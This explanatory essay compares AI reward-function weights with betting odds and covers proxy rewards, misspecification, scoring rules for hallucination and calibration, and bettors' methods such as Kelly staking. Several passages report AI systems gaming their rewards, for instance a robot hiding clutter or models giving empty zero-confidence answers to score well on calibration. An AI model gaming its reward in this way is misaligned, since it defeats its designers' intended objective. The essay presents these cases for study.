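# Why intended reward weightings fail to produce intended behavior in skilled optimizers

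## Reward weights and betting odds

The reward used to train an AI system commonly has several parts, each with a weight, a number that sets how much that part counts. Training pushes the system toward whatever earns the most under those weights, which may not be what the person who chose them intended. Betting odds also set payoffs, and skilled bettors search them for mistakes.

### How a reward trains a model

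Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output (an answer, a chess move, a turn of the steering wheel), a reward function gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Nobody tells the robot how to hold a mug, so it learns either how to do that or some other behavior that scores as well.

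Large language models go through this process after they have learned to predict text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual sources of the score. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check, such as a unit test. For open-ended answers, it often comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

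None of these scores is the intended objective, which is what the designer wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the score that training uses. In the household case that Dharna and colleagues describe, the intended objective is a clean house with everything where it belongs, and the proxy might be how little clutter is visible. A robot can score very well on that proxy by putting things under the table.

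Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if it ranks some outputs in a different order than the true objective does. This definition depends only on rankings, so a proxy whose raw scores are far off can still be harmless. They use "reward hacking" to mean that training moves a model toward outputs that score high on the proxy but do worse on the true objective.

*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) rewards answers to medical questions for their length, up to 50 words, and for the share of words that are not repeats. It also adds 0.3 for any sentence-ending punctuation and deducts 0.3 from answers under five words. A 50-word answer with no repeated words and a full stop at the end gets the maximum reward, whatever advice it contains. The paper acknowledges that the reward does not measure medical correctness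 and that the model has to rely on earlier training for its facts.

### A reward as a weighted sum

The usual way to combine several parts is to multiply each by its weight and add:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r is the score on one part of the reward, and each w is that part's weight. For example, an invented reward for a chatbot has three parts, each scored from 0 to 1: correctness, length (1 for a short answer, 0 for a long one) and politeness. The designer has two answers to score and is considering two sets of weights.

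| | Correctness | Length | Politeness | R with weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | R with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A: right, long, curt | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Answer B: wrong, short, gracious | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The correct answer scores higher with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but the wrong one scores higher with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and training with those weights would make wrong answers like it more common. The second set doesn't look absurd, since correctness still ties for the largest weight. A model that could be right, brief and polite every time would score 1.0 under either set, so the choice between them would hardly matter. Weights matter when the parts conflict or when one is much easier to satisfy than the rest.

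Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, unless the objective includes another term besides the weighted rewards. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves all the rankings unchanged, so a reward with n weights involves n − 1 real choices. But language-model training often subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model. Multiplying all the reward weights by ten then has the same effect on the optimum as cutting that penalty to a tenth.

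Real rewards of this form range from short formulas to systems with dozens of components. *OmniSapiens* (2026), which describes a model for interpreting social behavior, gives the task score a weight of 0.8, correct formatting 0.2, and a penalty for overlong responses a multiplier of 0.75. Judging by these numbers alone, length matters nearly as much as getting the answer right, but its real influence depends on how large the penalty gets and how often it applies. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much more complex reward for a model that transcribes document pages. It has thirty-four components in sixteen panels, which serve nine targets, and the developers set the weights separately for each training run. They penalize overlong outputs directly but not short ones, because penalizing short outputs can give an empty page a higher reward than half a page of text.

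Designers seem to choose reward weights mostly by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and asked authors how they had arrived at their rewards. Eight sets of authors described their process, and all eight had written down a weighted sum and then adjusted its terms or weights by hand until the trained car drove acceptably. This is a small sample from one field, but Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is general, and Shi and Knox still described trial and error as common in 2026.

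Reward weights are hard to choose partly because they combine quantities with different units. A driving reward has to add seconds of travel time to collisions and passenger discomfort, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, which has some precedent. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But someone still has to put a price on a passenger's fear, so the problem of choosing weights becomes one of choosing prices.

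### Three kinds of faulty reward

A reward can be wrong in ways other than having bad weights. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards. They sort the faults into three kinds and illustrate them with road traffic in a city that wants short commutes and, to keep carbon emissions down, little acceleration.

Misweighting occurs when a reward contains the right parts but gives them the wrong relative importance. In the traffic case, the reward includes both commute time and acceleration, but it puts too little weight on acceleration and so underpenalizes emissions.

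An ontological error is a reward that measures the right concept by the wrong quantity. Congestion could be measured by average commute time or average speed, but improving one can worsen the other. If a car waits on the ramp forever and never slows the highway traffic, average speed goes up, but so does the average commute, because the person in that car never arrives.

A reward has an error of scope when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, may push congestion onto local streets.

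*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still cites the classification, but its categories can overlap. One of the nine rewards, for a simulated pandemic policy, leaves out political cost, and Pan and colleagues classify this as an ontological error. Leaving a term out is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the error could also count as an extreme misweighting. The practical difference is that a designer can repair a misweighted reward by changing a number already in the formula, but to repair this one they must first realize that political cost is missing.

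This section is mainly about misweighting. A read-through is more likely to miss this fault than any other, because every item on the designer's list is present and only the proportions are wrong. It is also the fault that most resembles badly set betting odds.

### Odds, takeout and edge

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet pays back per unit staked, including the stake. At decimal odds of 5, a winning $10 bet returns $50, of which $40 is profit, and a losing bet returns nothing.

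The implied probability is 1 divided by the odds, here 1/5 or 20%. It is the chance of winning at which the bet breaks even on average. *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, warns against the natural mistake of treating 5 as the expected payout, when it is the payout if the bet wins. The expected payout is p × D, where p is the true probability of winning and D is the odds. It equals the stake only at the fair odds, D = 1/p.

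A bet's edge is its expected profit per unit staked:

edge = p × D − 1

Suppose the true chance behind those odds of 5 is 25%. The edge is 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25, so a $10 bet makes $2.50 on average, even though it loses three times out of four. If the true chance is 18%, the edge is 0.18 × 5 − 1 = −0.10, and the same bet loses $1 on average. Bettors can see the odds but have to estimate the true chance, and those who estimate 25% when it is 18% will wrongly believe they have an edge.

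Takeout is the share of the stakes that the track, bookmaker or exchange keeps. In an evenly matched tennis match, fair odds would be 2.00 on each player, but a bookmaker might offer 1.90 on both. With $100 staked on each side, the bookmaker collects $200, pays out $190 whoever wins, and keeps $10, a takeout of 5%. The implied probabilities are 52.6% each and add up to about 105%, so one can detect the takeout from the odds alone. A bettor who chooses a player by coin toss has an edge of 0.5 × 1.90 − 1 = −0.05. To profit, a bettor has to find a player whose true chance is above 52.6%, so knowing slightly more than the bookmaker isn't enough.

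### Who sets the payoff

Bookmakers offer fixed odds. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) explains that a bookmaker may change the odds at any time, but a bet already placed keeps the odds it had. Bookmakers start from an estimate of the probability that a bet will win. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2026) finds that they price for profit, as other firms do, taking into account how sensitive their customers are to price. The odds are therefore not a pure forecast, and the popular belief that bookmakers only want to even out the money on both sides is wrong.

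In pool betting, also called parimutuel betting, the stakes themselves set the odds. All the bets go into a pool, the operator removes the takeout, and the people who backed the winner share the rest. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, works through a pool of $1,000 with a 10% takeout, which leaves $900. If bettors had put $450 on the winning horse, each dollar on it returns $2. If they had put $600 on it, each dollar returns $1.50. In general the odds on horse i are

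Dᵢ = (1 − t) × V / Vᵢ

where V is the whole pool, Vᵢ the amount on that horse and t the takeout. The horse with $450 on it has 45% of the money and odds of 2, hence an implied probability of 50%. The five-point gap is the takeout at work, and a bettor who agrees exactly with the crowd loses by it. For every horse to be an equally good bet, each one's share of the money would have to match its chance of winning. Whelan remarks that this would be something of a coincidence, and the favorite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less on average than bets on likely ones, is a well-documented case of it failing.

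Bettors in a pool also don't know their odds until betting closes, although the operator displays running estimates, sometimes updated every 30 or 45 seconds. *Parimutuel versus fixed-odds betting* studied a horse-racing market that ran a pool and fixed odds side by side. It found that the early pool prices were largely uninformative, while the fixed odds were comparatively accurate from the start.

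A prediction market sells contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price in cents is also the implied probability in percent. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from the US exchange Kalshi on May 7, 2025, six days before the April inflation figure was released. A trader could buy a contract for 32 cents that paid a dollar if monthly inflation came in above 0.3% (decimal odds of about 3.1), or one for 72 cents that paid a dollar if it didn't. The two prices add up to $1.04. Other traders post these offers and the exchange only matches them, so the extra four cents are the gap between what buyers and sellers will accept. The exchange made its money from a fee on whoever accepted an offer, equal to 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract at a price of P dollars, before rounding. At 32 cents the fee is about a cent and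 a half, which raises the break-even probability from 32% to about 33.5%.

### What the comparison rests on

A bookmaker posts odds, and skilled bettors look for the ones that pay more than the true chance warrants. Similarly, a designer sets reward weights, and training tries many outputs and reinforces those that score best. Bettors and trained models are both optimizers in the sense that they search a fixed set of payoffs for the best return. They are liable to find odds or rewards that are too high or too low for the true chance of an event or the true value of an output.

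The analogy fits the bookmaker better than the pool, where no single person chooses the odds. Even the bookmaker differs from a reward designer in ways that could matter. After enough races, a bookmaker can check whether horses at odds of 5 win a fifth of the time. A designer has no similar check on the weight for politeness, because the right weight exists only in the intended objective, which perhaps nobody has written down. The bookmaker also loses money on bad odds and so has a strong reason to notice them. The designer has less reason to notice bad weights, since handing out reward loses the designer nothing and a rising score looks like success.

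No study appears to test the comparison directly, so for now it is an analogy, and it may hold for only some parts of the problem. How bettors treat bad odds is a reason to look for the same behavior in training, but showing that it happens there requires evidence from trained systems.

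## The probabilities and trade-offs that a set of weights implies

The weights in a reward determine how much of one thing the optimizer should give up to get more of another and, when outcomes are uncertain, how much risk is worth taking. Both follow by arithmetic, even if the designer never calculates them.

### Exchange rates

The invented chatbot reward gave correctness a weight of 0.6 and politeness 0.3, so a point of politeness is worth half a point of correctness. If both weights were 0.4, a point of politeness would be worth a full point of correctness, a trade few designers would accept if asked directly.

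One unit of part j makes up for the loss of wⱼ/wᵢ units of part i. This rate depends on the units of measurement as well as the weights. Suppose a driving reward deducts 0.01 per second of delay and 50 per crash. A crash lowers the reward as much as 5,000 seconds of delay, or 83 minutes. If someone later measures delay in minutes without changing the weight, a crash lowers the reward as much as about three and a half days of delay.

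### Break-even probabilities

Suppose an action earns G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, while not acting earns zero. If p is the chance of failure, the expected reward for acting is

(1 − p) × G − p × L = G − p × (G + L)

This is positive when p is below G/(G + L), which is the break-even probability of failure.

Suppose a car gets +1 for a finished trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. An optimizer that maximizes average reward will drive as long as it crashes on fewer than 1 trip in 51. At two trips a day, that allows a crash about every 25 days. A designer who would tolerate only one crash in 100,000 trips needs a penalty of 99,999 rather than 50. Knox and colleagues have done this kind of calculation for published driving rewards.

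The same calculation gives the implied probability of a bet. Risking 50 to win 1 is a bet at decimal odds of 51/50, or 1.02, which gives an implied probability of about 98%. Driving breaks even when the chance of a safe trip equals that probability.

Other terms in the reward can move the break-even point even if the crash penalty stays the same. If the car sits idle too often, the designer might deduct 0.5 for staying parked. Driving then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below 1.5/51, or 1 in 34 trips. The deduction is meant to discourage idling, but it also raises the crash risk the car will accept by 50%.

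The weights also set a break-even crash probability for choosing between slow and fast driving. Suppose a slow car never crashes and earns 1 per trip, a crash earns −50, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for arriving early. If a fast car crashes with probability p, it earns an average of 1.1 × (1 − p) − 50 × p per trip. This is more than the slow car earns as long as p is below 0.1/51.1, or one crash in every 511 trips.

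### The price of a wrong answer

A typical test of a language model gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula above, G is 1 and L is 0, so the break-even probability of failure is 1, and guessing raises the expected score unless the guess is certain to be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring helps explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence.

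Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under the usual grading a guess earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

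They propose charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers. If c is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays exactly when c is above t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
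|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 3, but its 2025 preprint misprints it as 2. Deducting a whole point for an error still encourages any answer with a better than even chance of being right.

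Developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, but these scores are not training rewards. The same scoring rule is also used in training, however. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning at the time gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

The penalty can also change which of two systems scores higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports an experiment in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, this check lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, but it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost a point. Those figures imply that the check removed about 19 errors per 100 questions and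 lost about 10 correct answers, so it raises the score at any penalty above roughly half a point. A developer who looks only at accuracy is in effect setting the penalty at zero, and will discard the check.

### Stating the penalty and training on it

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on four leading models of late 2025, which abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

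Smaller models respond even less to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve saved versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the payoffs imply that abstention should rise.

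One possible reason the models barely respond to the threshold is that they don't know how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by showing them a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, but they still barely responded to the threshold. Results clearly improved at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon made the comparison outside the model, using confidence scores recalibrated on questions with known answers. But scores recalibrated on one set of questions could do worse than always abstaining when applied to another set.

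These experiments describe the penalty to a model without necessarily having trained it on that penalty, so they provide little evidence of what an optimizer does when the penalty affects its reward. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, made the penalty part of the training reward. Each training prompt stated a target, and the penalty for a wrong answer was larger when the target was higher. The researchers attribute the failure of an earlier attempt partly to a step in the training algorithm that removed most of the difference between targets. Without that step, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to follow the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

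That is still short of the 90% requested. The gap was much larger on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, where the model's accuracy fell an average of 38 percentage points short of the targets. The model got under 5% of these questions right when it had to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a version of the same rule, gives the likely reason, which is that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of success. At a threshold of 0.85, that version gives 0.15 for a correct answer and deducts 0.85 for a mistake. These are Kalai and colleagues' scores multiplied by 1 − t, so the break-even point is the same.

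### Paying for an honest probability

A single threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below it. To learn the confidence itself, a designer can have the model output a probability and score that probability against the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Penalizing a model by the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) rewards exaggeration. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 70% loses 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it states 100%, it loses nothing when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.30.

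A scoring rule is strictly proper, in the definition that *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) uses, if the honest probability has a better expected score than any other report. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance. The logarithmic score also qualifies. It charges minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For the same answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average losses are:

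| Stated probability | Distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | **0.21** | **0.61** |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | **0.30** | 0.30 | infinite |

For the Brier score, a line of algebra covers every case. If the true chance is p and the model states q, the expected loss is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

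The model cannot change the last term once it has chosen its answer. The squared term reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p.

### Adding a probability score to the correctness reward

Damani and colleagues combined the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

R = o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. A model that states its true chance p earns p − p × (1 − p) = p² on average. Since this grows with p, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its chance honestly.

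This reward can be derived from a prediction market in which contracts that pay a dollar if the answer is right are on sale at every price from zero to a dollar. A trader who believes the chance is q buys every contract priced below q and makes o − t on the one priced at t. These profits add up to q × o − q²/2, and doubling that gives R. He and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their own score, that the reward Damani and colleagues use is twice the answer-or-abstain score added up over every threshold. The reward therefore gives all thresholds equal weight, which is itself a choice of weights.

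The relative weight of correctness matters too. If correctness counts λ instead of 1, an honest report earns λp − p × (1 − p) on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so honesty is better only when p is above 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, which looks like a moderate emphasis on calibration, the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove that λ must be at least 1 to remove this incentive under the Brier score, and that no finite λ removes it under the logarithmic score. With λ at 1, the logarithmic score still favors a deliberately wrong answer when the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

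Models do sometimes learn to give useless answers with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, with no reward for correctness, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned a perfect calibration score. In a small guessing game they built, where the model was usually unsure, training with the logarithmic score led it to nearly always give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier score, it made real guesses and got 34% right. On ordinary questions, though, accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score, close to the 62.1% with the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) has since found models gaming confidence rewards on practical datasets, using a wider family of rewards in which the reward for correctness can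 vary with confidence.

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions normally come with two paragraphs that hold the answer, but they removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

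| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding honest confidence barely reduced accuracy here. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the benefit varies by model. With Qwen3-8B, the same change in reward reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

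Later work has kept the basic design. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds a confidence estimate drawn from the model's reasoning. *SanSi* (2026) deducts the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, which on average pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score. In each of three training runs, *SanSi* had lower calibration error than ordinary supervised training (0.064 to 0.093, against 0.079 to 0.100), with accuracy within a percentage point.

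He et al. compared their own method, which directly trains the decision to abstain, with the combined reward. With the combined reward, they kept an answer only if its stated confidence reached the target. Neither way of rewarding confidence is clearly better so far. On a score that counts both correct answers and errors, the combined reward did better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) but worse with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 against 0.261).

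### What the scoring rules leave open

Proper scoring rules determine how to reward a stated probability, but not how much a crash, a delay or a rude reply should count. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit, so the right penalty depends on the use. They note that OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking, so the guidance is compatible with a confidence threshold for answering of either 1% or 99%.

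Kalai and colleagues accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold for a test, as long as the question states it. That works because the test only has to measure whether a model can follow the threshold. A driving reward can't rely on an arbitrary number because it determines how often a real car crashes.

Better forecasts would not correct the crash penalty either. Suppose training with a proper scoring rule has taught the car to predict crash probabilities perfectly, and it predicts a 1% chance that a trip will end in a crash. With a reward of +1 for finishing and −50 for crashing, the trip is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so the car sets off. Only a penalty above 99 would keep it parked, and to choose that penalty someone has to decide how many finished trips would offset one crash.

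## How skilled bettors find and use mispriced payoffs

Skilled bettors estimate the chance of each outcome and compare it with the chance that the odds imply. They bet only when they expect a profit after takeout, and then decide how much to stake. The comparison is simple arithmetic, so most of the difficulty is in estimating the chances and choosing the stakes.

### Estimating the chances

Bolton and Chapman (1986), in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, built an early statistical model of horse races. It is a multinomial logit model, which gives each horse a score and converts the scores in a race into probabilities. The score is a weighted sum of facts about the horse, the jockey and the race:

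vᵢ = θ₁xᵢ₁ + θ₂xᵢ₂ + θ₃xᵢ₃ + …

Horse i's chance of winning is then

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ))

Three horses with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have chances of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The score has the same form as a reward with several parts, but instead of setting its weights by hand, bettors fit them to make the results of past races most probable.

Bolton and Chapman had only 200 races to fit, so they used the order of finish as well as the winner. They could set the winner aside and treat the remaining horses as running another race for second place, which added another result to fit. They then tried betting strategies on races they had not used to fit the model. Small bets appeared to offer a positive expected return after the track's takeout, as long as the strategy excluded longshots.

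One likely reason for excluding longshots is that a small error in estimating a low probability has a large effect on the edge. At odds of 2.5, overestimating a horse's chance by one percentage point adds 0.025 to the apparent edge. At odds of 50, the same error adds 0.5, which can make a worthless bet look very profitable.

Bill Benter, a professional gambler, read the paper in a university library in Las Vegas and later built a much larger system for betting in Hong Kong. He published a report on the system in 1994, which cyda (2020) summarizes in *Bill Benter (1994) Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*. Benter recommended using at least 500 to 1,000 races to build and test a model, and used about 2,000 at first.

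Benter put much of his work into refining the model's inputs. For a horse's preferred distance, Bolton and Chapman had used a variable equal to 1 if three of its last four races were shorter than a mile, and 0 otherwise. Benter instead predicted, ignoring distance, where the horse should have finished in each past race, then measured how far the actual result differed. He judged such variables by whether they made the predictions more accurate. The number of races a horse had run was one of the more useful inputs by this measure, though he saw no common-sense reason why it should be.

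Chapman (2008) returned to the problem with more data in *Still Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, applying a 20-variable model to 2,000 Hong Kong races and finding clear evidence of positive returns from equal-sized bets. The model didn't use the public odds as an input.

### Why the best-looking bets disappoint

A bettor can lose money using a model that is right on average, because the bettor acts on only some of its estimates. The bets that look best are those where the model's estimate is furthest above the public's, and a mistake in either estimate can cause that gap.

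Benter expected the public to have information that the model lacked. Trainers know whether they intend to win, and stable staff know about secret workouts or whether the horse ate its breakfast. These people bet, and their bets move the odds. A horse that looks good in the data but has unusually long odds may have a problem that the data doesn't include.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 horses a 20% chance and 200 of them win, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. The public gives half of these horses a 25% chance and the other half 15%, and the true chances are 23% and 17%. With a takeout of 19%, roughly what Hong Kong charged at the time, the odds on the less popular half are 0.81/0.15 = 5.4. The model shows an edge of 0.20 × 5.4 − 1 = 8% on each of them, but the real edge is 0.17 × 5.4 − 1, a loss of about 8%. The model underestimates the popular half but shows no edge there, so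 a bettor who follows it backs only horses it overestimates.

Benter's remedy was to treat the model and the public as two experts and combine them. If f is the model's probability for a horse and π is the public's, the combined probability is proportional to

f^α × π^β

scaled so that the chances in each race add up to 1. Past races determine α and β, which set how much each expert counts. In the example, a well-fitted combination would bring the estimate for the less popular horses down from 20% to about 17%, and the bettor would leave them alone. A bet remains only if the model disagrees with the public strongly enough to leave an edge after this correction.

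The public probabilities have to exclude the takeout, or the correction will be too weak. Data Golf's *DG Betting Blog*, written by people who bet on golf, describes this mistake. They first assumed that averaging in the market's view could shrink an edge but never reverse it, which is true only of the raw implied probability. Suppose a model gives a golfer a 21% chance and the odds are 5, for an implied probability of 20%. Their average is 20.5%, which still favors a bet. But if the implied probabilities for the whole field add up to 108%, the market's real estimate is about 18.5%. The average is then 19.75%, and the bet has a negative edge.

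### How much to stake

A bettor with a real edge can still go broke by betting too much. The usual guide is the Kelly rule, which gives the fraction of the bankroll to stake:

f = (p × D − 1) / (D − 1)

Here f is the fraction of the bankroll to stake, p the chance of winning and D the decimal odds. The numerator is the edge, and the denominator is the profit per unit staked if the bet wins. The earlier bet at odds of 5, with a true chance of 25%, had an edge of 0.25, so the stake is 0.25/4, or 6.25% of the bankroll. Someone with $1,000 would bet $62.50.

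The rule comes from asking which stake makes the bankroll grow fastest over many bets. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f × (D − 1), and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Since results multiply, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

p × log(1 + f × (D − 1)) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly formula. Staking more raises the expected profit on each bet, because the edge is positive, but beyond the Kelly stake the losses take too much away from the money available for later bets. For the same bet at odds of 5, the results are:

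| Stake | Chance of winning at which Kelly recommends it | Long-run growth per bet if the true chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (half Kelly) | 22.5% | 0.6% |
| 6.25% (full Kelly) | 25% | 0.7% |
| 12.5% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 13.75% | 31% | −0.1% |

A bettor who mistakes a 25% chance for 31% will therefore lose money in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected profit. Benter similarly warns that overestimating the edge by more than a factor of two makes the bankroll shrink. Staking half the recommended amount keeps about three-quarters of the growth in this example and leaves much more room for error.

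Benter had other reasons to bet less than the full Kelly amount. Money needed for living expenses isn't available to bet, and bettors who stake the full amount often lose more than half their bankroll during downswings. In a betting pool, the bettor's own stake also lowers the odds. Suppose a pool holds $10,000, the takeout is 10%, and $1,500 is on a horse with a 20% chance of winning. The odds are 6, which gives the bettor a 20% edge. If the bettor adds $500, the odds drop to about 4.7 and the edge becomes an expected loss of 5.5%. The stake with the highest expected profit is only about $175. Hong Kong was attractive partly because people bet more than $10 million on each race, so even a large bet hardly moved the odds.

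Over five seasons, Benter bet on about 470 races a year. His operation made a profit in four seasons and lost about 20% of its starting capital in the other. Building a model with a significant advantage had taken about five person-years, and making the operation highly profitable took another five. Benter reported these results himself, and bettors whose systems failed after similar effort had less reason to write about them. But the profits came after a takeout of about 19%, which would be hard to overcome by luck over more than 2,000 races.

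### Using the bookmakers' own numbers

Bettors can find mispriced bets without a forecasting model. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) estimated the true odds by averaging the odds from up to 32 bookmakers, then looked for any bookmaker whose odds were well above that average. They suggest that bookmakers sometimes offer such odds to attract customers or to reduce their exposure to one result.

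They first checked the average odds against results from 479,440 football games played between 2005 and 2015. They divided 1 by the average odds to get a consensus probability, sorted the outcomes into narrow bands by that probability, and compared each band with how often those outcomes happened. The two matched very closely once they subtracted a constant for the bookmakers' margin, which was 3.4 percentage points for home wins, 5.7 for draws and 3.7 for away wins.

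Their rule was to bet when the best available odds exceeded

1 / (consensus probability − 0.05)

For example, if the average odds on a home win are 2.5, the consensus probability is 40% and the rule requires odds above 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Subtracting the 3.4-point margin gives a true chance of 36.6%, so a bet at odds of 2.9 has an estimated edge of about 6%.

| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
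| Simulation with closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation with odds 1 to 5 hours before the game, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Paper trading, with odds checked by hand but no money staked | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real bets | 265 | 8.5% |

Random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3% in the first simulation and roughly broke even in the second. The first simulation somewhat overstates the strategy's return, because Kaunitz and colleagues chose the value of 0.05 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.1 in simulation. The real bets made $957.50, but they are too few to establish much by themselves. Random betting would have matched the combined result of the real bets and paper trades about 1 time in 11. The evidence for the strategy therefore comes mostly from the two simulations, which assume that a bettor can get the odds on the screen. During paper trading, about 30% of those odds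 had already changed by the time someone looked, although the strategy remained profitable in a simulation that dropped 30% of games at random.

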